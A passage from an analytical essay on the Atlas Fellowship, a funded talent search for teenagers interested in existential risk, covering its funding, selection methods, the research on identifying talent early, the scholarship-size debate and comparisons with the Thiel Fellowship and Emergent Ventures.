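# The Atlas Fellowship's theory of change: finding talented teenagers early for work on existential risk

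## The Atlas Fellowship and the reasoning behind it

The Atlas Fellowship was a scholarship and summer programme for high school students. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx started it in Berkeley, California, in 2022. It took students for two summers and closed in November 2023. The founders hoped that some of the teenagers they chose would later work on very large problems, including existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Advanced AI was one of their main examples, and they gave it special emphasis in the programme's second year.

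Vollmer called Atlas a "talent search program". A talent search looks for unusually able people and supports them, usually before they have a record of achievement. Any such programme has a theory of change, the chain of causes by which its staff expect its activities to achieve its goal. Atlas's chain starts when a sixteen-year-old applies and ends, perhaps ten years later, with that person doing research or policy work that makes a catastrophe less likely and that they would not have done without Atlas. The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme is its counterfactual effect.

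Atlas drew its funders and much of its staff from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Vollmer, who posts on the movement's forum as Jonas V, had previously run two EA organisations, the grantmaker EA Funds and a research group, the Center on Long-Term Risk. The founders also drew heavily on the rationality community, whose members try to reason better and correct their biases, and to a lesser extent on Progress Studies, a loose field that studies why science and economies advance. For a while, Atlas's unofficial working title was "Progress Fellowship".

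### What the students got

The founders announced the programme on 3 April 2022 in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022). They offered a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer programme to about 100 talented students from anywhere in the world, and anyone in high school or aged 14 to 19 could apply. The next year, the fellowship reduced the award to $10,000 and offered it with a free 11-day programme to up to 100 fellows. Up to 100 finalists could receive $1,000 and a book.

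The 2022 programme ran five times, for 11 days each. The website that carried Vollmer's closing letter, the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), lists 111 fellows from 18 countries. *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, Impala's summary of the organisation's tax filings, lists 106 students in groups of 8 to 31, with four groups in Berkeley and one in the UK. For 2023, Intellispect, which also works from the tax filings, lists three programmes in Berkeley with 88 students. Atlas gave scholarships to 99 fellows that year and smaller awards to 134 finalists. Fellows didn't have to attend, which may explain why there were fewer students than scholarships. Roughly 200 teenagers attended in person over the two years. Some were still drawing down their scholarships in 2024, after the programmes had ended.

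Each day at Atlas had four to seven hours of optional workshops and activities, according to Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Program*, a copy of the programme's own description. The core classes in 2023 covered epistemic rationality (how to form accurate beliefs), markets, agency, mathematical modelling and integrity. Students could add electives on machine learning, game theory, ending poverty, climate change, or the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They practised Fermi estimates (getting a rough answer to a hard question by multiplying a few sensible guesses) and Bayesian reasoning (adjusting your confidence in a belief as evidence comes in). Other activities included foam swords and a challenge to build a working food delivery startup.

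Afterwards, the Atlas Fellowship offered eight-week projects that fellows ran themselves, an online community, mentoring, and a fund that made quick grants to fellows' projects and invested in their companies. It also helped fellows apply to top American and British universities.

### Who paid

The main funder was Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its first grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the EA movement. Two more grants followed, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates the last one to April 2023.

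| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose, as the funder described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5 million | Scholarships and a summer programme, to help students pursue "highly impactful careers" |
| By June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $5 million | Scholarships for educational opportunities, and a summer programme |
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1.8 million | General support, including "applied research" on large-scale talent search |
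| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $2 million | General support for developing large-scale talent search and scholarships |

The Future Fund belonged to the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and gave money to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In roughly its first four months, it made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it described its main objective for the year as "bold and decisive tests of new funding models" (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Besides Atlas, it funded other projects for teenagers. The same update lists $1 million for Non-Trivial, a programme that introduces students to major world problems, and $300,000 for Ray Amjad to set up another organisation that would search for top young students around the world. FTX went bankrupt that November, and Open Philanthropy was the only funder that Atlas's website named in 2023.

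### The argument in five claims

The organisers gave their reason in a few sentences, which they used in both years. Many of the world's problems are short of talented people. Meanwhile a lot of talented people are in high school, "rowing to get into Harvard" or sending some other costly signal, which is to say doing something mainly because it's hard enough to impress an admissions office. Give these students money, courage and good intellectual company, and they can start on things that matter instead. (The help with university applications sits a little oddly with this. Still, a student who feels safe about getting in has less need to row.)

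That explains why somebody should help talented teenagers, but not why a funder worried about catastrophes should prefer them to, say, graduate students. Open Philanthropy had given a reason in 2021, in a call for proposals by Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel. It guessed that people take up new ideas and opportunities more readily when they are young and have fewer commitments, and it thought a survey of about 200 promising people supported this. The first project it suggested was a free two-week summer school in Oxford that would teach promising high school students about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The models were SPARC, an American summer programme in reasoning for mathematically talented teenagers, and ESPR, its European counterpart. Open Philanthropy hoped eventually to support whole organisations that ran such programmes at scale. Atlas,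 which its founders announced the following spring, looks a lot like a response to that call.

Put the organisers' reason together with the funder's, and with the size of the scholarship, and you get an argument with five claims:

1. A few people matter far more than most. Impact is heavy-tailed, so that a small number of people account for most of the total effect.
2. Selectors can identify those people in their teens, or at least find a group that contains unusually many of them.
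3. Money and a good programme attract such teenagers, and free them to do something more useful than polishing a college application.
4. Early contact with important problems, and with people who take them seriously, changes what they go on to work on.
5. The gain from those who change direction justifies the cost of the whole programme and the years of waiting.

The claim about heavy tails makes it look sensible to spend so much on so few people. The funders committed the $13.8 million in the table, or about $69,000 for each of the roughly 200 students who attended, though Atlas may not have spent all of it on the fellows. If, for illustration, one student in twenty ends up reducing catastrophic risks and would otherwise have done something unrelated, each of those careers cost about $1.4 million. That seems like a lot for a competent but replaceable researcher, but it's cheap for someone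 who turns out to be among the few people with a real influence on how a dangerous technology develops.

Heavy tails also make a programme like this hard to evaluate. If one fellow in a hundred has the outsized effect the funders wanted, a group of 111 would still contain no such person about a third of the time, by chance. A disappointing decade from the 2022 fellows therefore wouldn't refute the theory, and one spectacular success would only weakly support it. It is also early to judge, since someone who was 16 in the summer of 2022 would be 20 in the summer of 2026 and quite likely still at university.

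Another difficulty, which I think is the most important in the argument, comes from combining good selection with a large counterfactual effect.

The better the selectors are at spotting teenagers who will achieve a lot, the less those teenagers need the programme. A student with an olympiad gold medal and a research project will probably do well whatever happens at a summer camp. Most of the programme's effect therefore has to come from changing what able people succeed at. Accounts differ on whether Atlas was trying to do that.

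### What the funder wanted and what the organisers wanted

Open Philanthropy filed all three of its grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as a danger of grave and perhaps permanent harm to people across the whole world. The category is wider than existential risk because it includes disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a terrible pandemic.

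The wording varies from page to page. In *Atlas Fellowship*, Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, lists the first grant under work on growing the community of people "working to improve the long-run future". For the same grant, Open Philanthropy describes these people as working "to reduce global catastrophic risks". Good Ventures lists the April 2023 grant under growing and empowering "the EA community". The team at Open Philanthropy used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and one site seems to have kept the older language, which probably explains the difference.

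Under every label, though, the aim was to bring in more people. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the team wanted "to increase the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events" and to help them achieve their goals. Open Philanthropy's description of the April 2023 grant still gave the purpose of Atlas's activities as helping talented high school students "pursue impactful careers".

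That same year, Vollmer described Atlas in terms that are hard to reconcile with this. He said its admissions process selected for rationality, intelligence and agency rather than "value alignment", which in EA circles means already sharing the movement's values. He also said the programme optimised for intellectual and entrepreneurial development rather than changes in career plans. He wanted instructors to help students clarify and achieve their own values without trying to change those values. Atlas's staff openly said that EA and the rationality community had inspired them, but they saw the fellowship as an experiment in going beyond both. Vollmer was probably not just reassuring nervous parents, since many of his readers already worried about AI and would have been delighted to hear about career changes.

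The mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Atlas Fellowship* doesn't mention careers either. It lists reasoning skills, ambition, community and resources that students might use to find solutions to "broken parts of our civilization". The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Atlas Fellowship*, shows a small trace of the same shift. An editor replaced the statement that Atlas helped students "pursue high-impact careers" with one saying that it helped them with thinking tools, a scholarship and support for their projects.

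The two descriptions imply different tests of success. For the funder, Atlas succeeded if it increased the number of people who work, or will work, on preventing catastrophes. A fellow who takes up AI safety research at 22 counts if Atlas is the reason. If the fellow would have done so anyway, only the speed or skill that Atlas added counts. A fellow who founds a software company counts for very little, even if they valued the program. To measure this, an evaluator would have to follow the fellows for years and compare them with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.

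On Vollmer's account, the software founder might be a success, and so might a fellow who carefully studied the arguments about AI risk and came away unconvinced. The goal is for fellows to reason better and attempt more ambitious things than they otherwise would have, and staff can check some of that within months by asking them, as Atlas did. The weakness of this goal is that Atlas could hardly fail to meet it. Vollmer called it a "testable prediction" that good things would come from the community he was building, but he didn't say which good things, how many, or by when.

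Both accounts could be sincere. A funder might reasonably expect that if you gather very able teenagers, teach them to think about small probabilities and large numbers, and include AI risk in the curriculum, a fair share of them will choose to work on it without any pushing. Open Philanthropy seems to have thought this way about SPARC. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC*, a $180,000 grant from August 2024, describes the programme in terms of quantitative and applied reasoning skills, yet the grant is listed under the same catastrophic-risk heading as Atlas. But the choice of topics then matters a great deal, because eleven days with a special focus on AI are not a neutral introduction to the world's problems, even if nobody tells students what to conclude.

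Atlas was also a pilot. When Open Philanthropy made the December 2022 grant, it described Atlas's work as "applied research for developing large-scale talent search and scholarship programs", and Vollmer wrote in his closing letter that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year. A pilot can be worth the money even if fewer participants enter the intended careers than its funder hoped, provided the people who run the next programme learn from it which applicants to look for, how much to offer them and what to teach.

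## Whether exceptional teenagers can be identified early

A talent search can select teenagers for their current ability, their likely achievement as adults, or their willingness to work on a given problem. Current ability is fairly easy to test, but selectors have to guess at future achievement and willingness. Atlas's funder needed people with both, and a student can easily have one without the other. A brilliant medallist may spend their career at a trading firm, and a sixteen-year-old who cares a great deal about pandemics may become a mediocre biologist.

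### How Atlas chose its fellows

In 2023, applicants began with a form that took 30 to 60 minutes and included short puzzles. In one, which the Atlas Fellowship put on its website, Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and whether Carmen has it is unknown. Applicants had to work out whether anyone with the gene is analysing someone without it.

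It's tempting to say that there isn't enough information, but the answer is yes. If Carmen has the gene, she is analysing Darius, who lacks it. If she doesn't, Brett is analysing her. (This is a reworded version of a well-known puzzle about married and unmarried people, so some applicants had probably met it before.)

Students who passed spent another two to five hours writing short answers to questions such as whether human food or human music would appeal more to aliens. Atlas said it wanted "fresh and weird arguments" rather than polished essays. The last stage was a 30-minute video interview, sometimes followed by more individual or group interviews.

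Atlas named four traits and thought a promising applicant would probably have at least three:

- Intellectual ability, as shown by olympiad medals, original research, or a score of at least 1500 out of 1600 on the SAT, an American college admissions test.
- Agency, meaning that the student starts ambitious projects without being told to.
- An affinity for truth, meaning that the student looks for ideas that challenge their opinions and changes their mind when the evidence does.
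- Intellectual curiosity, such as a deep knowledge of plants or of the customs of medieval Chinese peasants.

The puzzles and test scores measure present ability. Agency and curiosity serve more to predict future behaviour, since a student who already starts projects unprompted will probably keep doing so. The four traits don't include a wish to prevent catastrophes, which fits Vollmer's statement that Atlas didn't select for shared values. However, a second list on the same site, apparently a draft, adds an interest in rationality and "takes ideas seriously". One 2022 fellow also recalled that applicants had to analyse an essay on AI risk. Such a process will tend to favour students who enjoy this kind of material, whatever their values.

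The selection process may also favour students from some schools. One finalist complained that applicants had to frame their answers to match how Atlas's staff thought, much as they would for an American university, and that students at elite schools learn to do this better. Atlas told students from unusual backgrounds that solving its problems would be enough, but the rest of the process relied on writing and talking.

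### Olympiads as a ready-made talent search

Before Atlas, several EA projects had tried to interest school students in the movement's ideas, and mostly failed. The best known, Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), sent presenters into schools and helped students set up groups. Together, these projects took more than five years of full-time work. A former coordinator of one of them counted three students who had joined a university group or changed career as a result.

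Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, argued that this was poor evidence about teenagers, because the projects had been brief and barely selective. He would expect equally little from showing a few videos to a few hundred random university students. He preferred to look at SPARC and ESPR, which recruited students who had done well in science and mathematics olympiads. He knew a "decent number" of their alumni who had gone on to work directly on the problems that EA ranks highest. He admitted that it was hard to show the camps had caused this, and that talent is probably harder to judge in high school than later.

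Shlegeris was right that SHIC's failure is only weak evidence against a selective programme. But SPARC and SHIC differed in how long they kept their students as well as in how they chose them, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. SHIC's manager also saw no clear link between a school's academic ranking and its interest in the more advanced workshops. This is slight evidence against the view that abler students are more receptive, though picking a good school is a much cruder way to select for ability than picking a medallist.

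Another drawback of olympiad students is that somebody has already found them. *EA outreach to high school competitors* (Nikola, 2021) proposed giving talks and handing out books at competitions. An ESPR instructor warned in response that there were so few competitors, especially in Britain and the United States, that several programmes might pester the same people. A SPARC alumnus whom Atlas had rejected later raised a similar concern about Atlas, noting that many fellows seemed to have come through olympiad communities and asking which of them would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If few would have, Atlas could have chosen its fellows very well and still added little.

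### What early performance predicts

Olympiad scores predict later achievement in mathematics to some extent. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. IMO contestants solve six problems for up to 42 points. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Someone who scored 35 would be about 20 percentage points more likely to earn the PhD than someone who scored 15, even though both were among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

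The same data give some support to the claim about heavy tails. Only 22% of the contestants took a PhD in mathematics, and 0.2%, or about nine people, won a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win one as people with PhDs from the ten top-ranked mathematics departments. That ratio is imprecise because it is based on a handful of winners, but medallists' lead was much bigger for rare honours than for ordinary publications.

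Atlas had a harder task than identifying future mathematicians, because mathematics contests are good preparation for mathematics. Nobody has comparable data on whether contest results predict who will write a good AI regulation or run a research group well.

Agarwal and Gaule's findings also give Atlas a partial defence against the complaint about olympiad networks. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics PhD than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Olympiads had already identified these students, but many didn't go into research. A programme could therefore do a lot for a medallist from a poor country without having to discover them, though some of these students may have preferred better-paid work. The defence is much weaker for an American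 medallist who is on the way to MIT. Olympiads also don't reach everyone. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but won 64% of the gold medals.

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic picture. It reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 leading adult performers in fields such as science, music, sport and chess. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of those who competed internationally as adults hadn't done so as juniors. In chess, nearly 90% of the world's top ten under-14s were not in the later adult top ten.

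Yet in the same review, junior internationals had about 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching senior international championships. Both findings can be true because the other athletes make up more than 99% of the total, so even a tiny success rate among them produces most of the adult stars. This should worry a national team that wants every future champion, but Atlas only needed a group with unusually many promising people, and odds 49 times as high are excellent for that purpose.

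The review's advice to selectors is more doubtful. Güllich and colleagues recommend choosing young people who are above average and have practised several disciplines, rather than the top early performers. They argue that among elite adults, the very best had often performed worse than their rivals when young. For example, chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 62 points lower at 14 than those who ranked fourth to tenth.

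That pattern can appear even if early ability always helps. Suppose people reach the top through early brilliance, later improvement, or a mixture. Anyone at the top who wasn't brilliant early must have improved a great deal, so within the elite, weak early performance goes with strong later performance. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) gives the example of short players who do well in the NBA. They had to be extraordinarily good to get in, and no coach should conclude that height is a handicap. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), calls the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, reports simulations in which selection alone makes useful predictors look weak or harmful, and finds similar patterns in chess and athletics data.

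Güllich and colleagues considered whether a narrow range of performers or regression to the mean could explain their results, and rejected both because neither would turn a positive relationship negative. But selecting people based on adult success can do that, so the critics' argument seems stronger to me. The finding that most adult stars weren't junior stars still holds, but it gives Atlas no reason to turn medallists away.

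The review also uses the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running project that tracks gifted children into adulthood. Using data on 2,329 people who had scored in the top 1% at age 12, and a much larger population dataset, the review reports that 99% of people who were either top-1% children or top-5% earners in their mid-thirties were not both. This figure sounds worse than it is, because there are five times as many top earners as top-scoring children. Even if every top-scoring child became a top earner, the figure would be 80%. If test scores had nothing to do with pay, it would be just over 99%.

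Childhood scores predicted pay poorly. But pay is an odd measure of success for a programme that hoped to produce safety researchers and civil servants, and Güllich and colleagues cite the same project as evidence that gifted children are more likely than others to excel as adults.

### How many of 100 places would go to the wrong people

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 5,000 students apply, and 50 of them (1%) will go on to do exceptional work. The selectors score everybody and take the top 100. A false positive is a student who gets a place and doesn't become exceptional. How many there are depends on the correlation between the selectors' scores and later achievement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, the results look like this:

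| Correlation | Exceptional students chosen | False positives | Exceptional students rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 1 | 99 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 80 | 30 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the selectors do ten times better than a lottery and are still wrong about 90 of their 100 choices.

A correlation of 0.5 is probably generous. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people with mentors in AI safety research, offers a rough comparison. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what applicants submitted with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three groups of 55 to 67 fellows, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. (The written summary gives "<25%" for all three, which doesn't match its own table.) Atlas's task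 was probably harder, because it had to predict how teenagers would do ten years later rather than how people would do within a single programme.

The earlier cost example assumed that five students in 100 would change direction. If only ten in 100 are exceptional, Atlas would have to redirect half of them to get five exceptional careers. The others might still do useful work, but the case for spending this much rested on the rare person with an outsized effect, who is the hardest to identify. *Why the tails come apart* points out that the players with the fastest recorded tennis serves weren't the best players of their time.

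### Predicting who will care

Willingness may be even harder to predict. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay observed that good students put a lot of effort into pleasing authority figures and might enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. An interviewer can easily mistake this enthusiasm for conviction.

Two university EA groups checked whether admissions scores for their introductory discussion courses predicted who would stay involved. The courses were for undergraduates and other students, so the comparison with Atlas is loose. The Yale group ranked the people it admitted by interview score, then by later involvement, from running the group down to dropping out and never reappearing. The correlations between the two rankings over four terms were -0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and -0.07. After noticing that some people who had barely got in became very active, the group decided to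 accept everyone above a basic standard.

Its data can't show that the interviews were useless. Each ranking included at most 17 people, and the true correlation in the last of the four terms could plausibly have been anywhere from -0.60 to 0.51. The group also had no useful involvement scores for the people it had turned away, the same problem as in the basketball example.

At the London School of Economics (LSE), total application scores didn't predict involvement either. Students with better interviews got more involved, but students with better written applications got less involved, so the two effects cancelled out. The group's ratings of altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment didn't predict overall performance on the course, but interviews did. Interviews were also the only part of the application that predicted how well people contributed to discussions.

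The LSE sample was also small, but the result has a fairly ordinary explanation. In the group interviews, applicants discussed an article and made a Fermi estimate, which is close to what they would do on the course. Atlas's interviews and odd written questions could plausibly have picked out students who would enjoy Atlas for the same reason. Choosing those students would have helped the eleven days go well, but it is much weaker evidence about what they would choose to work on at 26.

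## What the scholarship money was for, and the comparison with the Thiel Fellowship and Emergent Ventures

An award of $50,000 might attract strong applicants who would otherwise ignore an unknown summer programme. It might also let winners do something they couldn't otherwise afford, such as taking a year out or turning down a dull job that would pay off their college debt.

These reasons call for different scholarships. To attract applicants, a programme has to announce a large sum in advance and pay it even to students with rich parents, who may be the hardest to tempt. To free people, it should give the most to those who are short of money, and it can decide the amount after hearing what they want to do. A flat $50,000 for every fellow is better suited to attracting applicants than to freeing people.

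In public, though, the organisers talked about freedom. In the 2022 version of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, they offered students the chance to "not worry about money". The next year, under the same title, they advertised a $10,000 award, a fifth of the earlier sum, and changed the phrase to "worry less about money".

Fellows in 2022 could use the scholarship for tuition, books, technology, professional travel or living costs during an unpaid internship. Atlas held the money in trust until they turned 18. They could then withdraw some each year and receive the rest after university, or take it all at once. The yearly option helped because universities sometimes cut financial aid when a student wins an outside scholarship. A co-founder insisted that the money was for education only, but sceptics replied that nobody seemed to check how fellows spent a lump sum.

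### The dispute over $50,000

In early 2023, the SPARC alumnus whom Atlas had rejected read about the latest grant from Open Philanthropy and asked on the EA Forum why high schoolers needed $50,000 each. The critic added up the prizes:

- 100 scholarships of $50,000
- 20 scholarships of $12,000 for fellows of Atlas India, a sister programme
- $1,000 for each of 500 finalists
- a $1 million fund for fellows' projects

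That makes $6.74 million before anyone has paid for teaching, a venue or flights. With those included, the critic estimated a cost of $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow, but didn't show the working. It's a believable figure, since funders committed about $69,000 per student over two years, and the second year's scholarships were much smaller. (The critic was less reliable on furniture. The post repeated a rumour about a $10,000 coffee table, and the man whose organisation later bought the table said it cost about $2,200.)

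The critic guessed that $25,000 would attract 80% to 90% of the same applicants, and suspected that $5,000 to spend on anything would attract just as many good ones. Those guesses are consistent only if students care a great deal about choosing how to spend the money. Still, there was some evidence that large awards weren't necessary. SPARC and ESPR had attracted very able students for almost a decade without offering anything like $50,000. The critic also pointed to Non-Trivial's scholarships of about $500 and to Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that attracted exceptional people with a few thousand dollars.

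One of Atlas's defenders replied that most Emergent Ventures grants were closer to $10,000 and that nobody had shown whom Non-Trivial's scholarships attracted. But even this defender would have preferred an award of $10,000 to $30,000.

Another commenter made a better case for the full sum, arguing that potential impact is heavy-tailed, so it could be worth an extra $45,000 to get one fellow from the 99th percentile rather than ten from the 95th. By this reasoning, rich parents are a reason to offer more, because a student who doesn't need money is harder to persuade. Trading firms similarly pay enormous salaries to attract staff, whether or not the staff need the money.

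The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that selectors can tell the 99th percentile from the 95th, and the evidence on early selection gives little reason to think they can. It also assumes that the larger award appeals especially to the very best students, rather than equally to students of all abilities.

### What fellows did with the freedom

Several fellows joined the discussion. One had a place at Cambridge but might have to turn it down, because a top university would leave them about $150,000 in debt even with the Atlas money. Another could afford college without help but was considering a year abroad at a company that might not pay, and didn't expect their parents to support that. A third said that most large scholarships must be spent on tuition, while this one could also pay for research, small projects and private tutors.

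These accounts are plausible, and they answer the complaint that money is useless to a student with rich parents. However, they don't explain why the award was $50,000, which is too little to solve the Cambridge student's problem and much more than a conference or a few months of tutoring costs. Another fellow said that many, themselves included, hadn't spent any of the money several months after the programme. This suggests that a lot of them had no immediate use for it, though it isn't a sign of waste, since the award didn't expire.

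Vollmer had also polled the fellows on who would benefit from a "full ride", a scholarship that covers the whole cost of college. Of the 50 to 60 who answered, 7 said their parents were already paying for everything and 9 already had a full ride. Another 36 said a full ride would help their career or let them borrow less, and 23 thought they could attend a better college if money were no concern.

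The poll is evidence against the idea that most fellows were rich, but weaker evidence than the fellow who reported it believed. Fellows were asked about a full ride, which can be worth several times $50,000, so the results don't show what the actual scholarship changed. Only about half of the fellows answered, and a commenter noted that anyone who thought Atlas might start offering full rides had a good reason to say yes. If the 16 who already had their costs covered each received the standard award, Atlas gave them a total of $800,000.

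A researcher with no connection to Atlas gave the most convincing argument for money without a fixed purpose. He had sold corporate software and taught maths to pay for his early research, and wished he had that time back. EA funders did support young people with good projects, but he thought his application at that stage would have been very awkward. When somebody asked why Atlas restricted the money to academic expenses if freedom was the point, he conceded that this was fair.

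### Applicants who come for the money

A large prize also attracts people who are after the money. One commenter worried about "grifters", and another called the $50,000 an "anti-filter" for commitment. The second commenter pointed to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities and had found good founders without offering much money.

This was a bigger problem for Atlas's funder than for most scholarship providers. Open Philanthropy wanted people who would care about preventing catastrophes, whereas an Ivy League university doesn't much mind if a brilliant student comes for the prestige. A larger award could raise the applicants' average test score while lowering the share who would ever change their plans. One fellow who later taught at Atlas admitted that students could take the money and ignore the curriculum, though he said in his experience they didn't.

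He also saw an advantage in the incentive, because applicants competing for $50,000 had a strong reason to understand the essay on AI risk properly. The prize may therefore have led hundreds of students whom Atlas never admitted to read it with some care. But they were also practising how to please the judges, and a $1,000 essay prize might have had much the same effect.

### Two programmes that paid for something else

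Forum users compared Atlas with the Thiel Fellowship and Emergent Ventures. The researcher who had sold software mentioned the Thiel Fellowship as a precedent for giving young people large sums, and the critic raised Emergent Ventures as an example of giving small ones. Atlas's organisers don't appear to have discussed either in public, though Vollmer did credit Progress Studies. In 2022, a twenty-year-old who was too old for Atlas asked about alternatives and mentioned being ineligible for the Thiel Fellowship. The reply, apparently from an organiser, named ESPR and SPARC.

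The investor Peter Thiel announced his fellowship in 2010, a day after he and three colleagues thought of it on a plane. They called it "the anti-Rhodes scholarship" (Martins, *Permission to Think For Yourself*, 2026). It originally gave teenagers $100,000 to skip college. The Thiel Foundation doubled the award to $200,000 (Thiel Foundation, 2025), and the twelve fellows named in April get $250,000 each (Thiel Foundation, 2026). According to the Thiel Fellowship's *FAQ*, applicants must be 22 or younger, have no degree, and show "meaningful progress toward a concrete vision". Students have to drop out to accept. The foundation takes no share in their companies.

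For the first class, staff had thick binders on 40 finalists. Danielle Strachman, who had co-founded a school, sometimes began by asking everyone to close their eyes and give a thumbs up or down for each name, a method she had used with fourth graders. This stopped people from copying the most confident person in the room.

Emergent Ventures gives smaller sums and has much broader interests. The economist Tyler Cowen runs it from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The Mercatus Center's *Emergent Ventures* describes short-term support for people to develop and test ideas quickly, and says that a $1 million grant from the Thiel Foundation launched the programme. In George Mason University's *Mercatus Center Launches Emergent Ventures* (2018), the Thiel Foundation's president said that academics avoid risk to keep their peers' esteem and venture capitalists avoid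 it to get reliable profits, which leaves a gap in support for unproven ideas.

Cowen screens most of the applications himself, according to George Mason University (2025), and sometimes supports people who are still in high school. Emergent Atlas' *The full atlas*, an unofficial list with no connection to the Atlas Fellowship, includes 1,082 Emergent Ventures grantees. In the most recent group, 5 of the 16 were 16 to 18 years old. One sixteen-year-old in an earlier group got a grant to attend a rationality meeting, a purpose very close to that of Atlas.

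| | Atlas Fellowship | Thiel Fellowship | Emergent Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Up to 19, before college | Up to 22, without a degree | Any; some grantees are 14 |
| Sum | $50,000, then $10,000 | $100,000 at the time; $250,000 in 2026 | Varies; about $10,000 by one forum estimate |
| Condition | Spend it on education or professional development | Leave college and work full-time on a project | Usually a stated project, sometimes "general career support" |
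| Selection | Puzzles, written answers and interviews | Evidence of progress, then staff judgement | Mostly Cowen's own judgement |
| Goal | Students who reason well and tackle large problems | New companies and other ventures | Risky ideas that could improve society |

The Thiel Fellowship is a poor precedent for Atlas's $50,000. Its fellows give up college and work full-time for two years, so they need something to live on. Most Atlas fellows still had to finish high school. Requiring fellows to leave college also discourages people who only want the money, because they would have to give up something they value. Atlas asked for almost nothing in return. One commenter thought a closer match was Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship, which supports people of about college age who are ready to start projects.

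Emergent Ventures is a more useful comparison because it sometimes gives more money to people it has already funded. An unofficial list of its awards marks several as "top-ups" to earlier grants. A funder who starts small can see what somebody does with a little money before offering more. Atlas could have done this with its existing $1 million fund for fellows' projects, but it put five times as much into scholarships whose size it fixed before meeting anyone.

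### Why a list of successes proves so little

Former Thiel fellows include Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; Dylan Field of the design company Figma; and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The Thiel Foundation says fellows have founded companies or projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Fortune (2025) concluded that former fellows "prove that dropping out can result in serious success".

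They do prove that it can, but they don't show that dropping out or the fellowship helped. The foundation has supported more than 300 people, and a list of famous ones leaves out the rest, as well as similar people who applied and didn't get in. The early fellows came from places like MIT, Harvard, Yale and Stanford, and GOOD's *Will PayPal Billionaire Peter Thiel's Team of College Dropouts Change Learning* was already asking where applicants of that calibre would have ended up anyway.

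The same person can also appear on two programmes' lists and be counted twice. Claire Wang, a 2026 Thiel fellow who builds simulations of nervous systems, appears to be the Claire Wang who received an Emergent Ventures grant for brain emulation in 2025. Both programmes may have helped her, but they can't both take full credit for what she does next.

There is another problem with using Emergent Ventures' best-known results as evidence about teenagers. George Mason University mentions one of the first COVID-19 saliva tests and a start-up that identified more than 150,000 prisoners who could safely leave prison early. Both are impressive, but the saliva test came through Fast Grants, an emergency programme for scientists, so we can learn very little from it about giving money to a sixteen-year-old.

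A better method is to compare people who barely got in with people who barely missed. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2017) does this for Start-Up Chile, a government programme for new companies. Cash and shared office space had no detectable effect on fundraising, size or survival. Companies that also received schooling in how to run a business raised about three times as much money (an average of $112,000 instead of $37,000) and had twice as many employees.

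This result is a reason not to assume that money must help able people who lack it, though start-ups may differ from teenagers and a comparison near the cutoff can miss a large effect on the very best applicants. Winning may also help by itself. In a study of 4,328 ventures in 87 American start-up competitions, winners were more likely to raise money later, whatever the cash prize. Martins describes something similar at the Thiel Fellowship, where selection became an accomplishment in its own right as the programme grew famous. The same effect at Atlas would conflict with its aim of freeing students from the pursuit of credentials.

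### What the extra $40,000 had to buy

The 2022 award was $40,000 larger than the 2023 one. For 100 fellows, that comes to $4 million.

Suppose the extra money only attracts applicants. To justify the spending, one additional career in reducing catastrophic risks would have to be worth $4 million to the funder, or four would have to be worth $1 million each.

In the earlier invented example of 5,000 applicants, a correlation of 0.5 gave the selectors 10 exceptional students. If the larger award doubled the applicants to 10,000, and the newcomers were as good as the others, the pool would contain 100 exceptional students. The selectors would still have only 100 places and still make many mistakes, so they would get about 13 of them.

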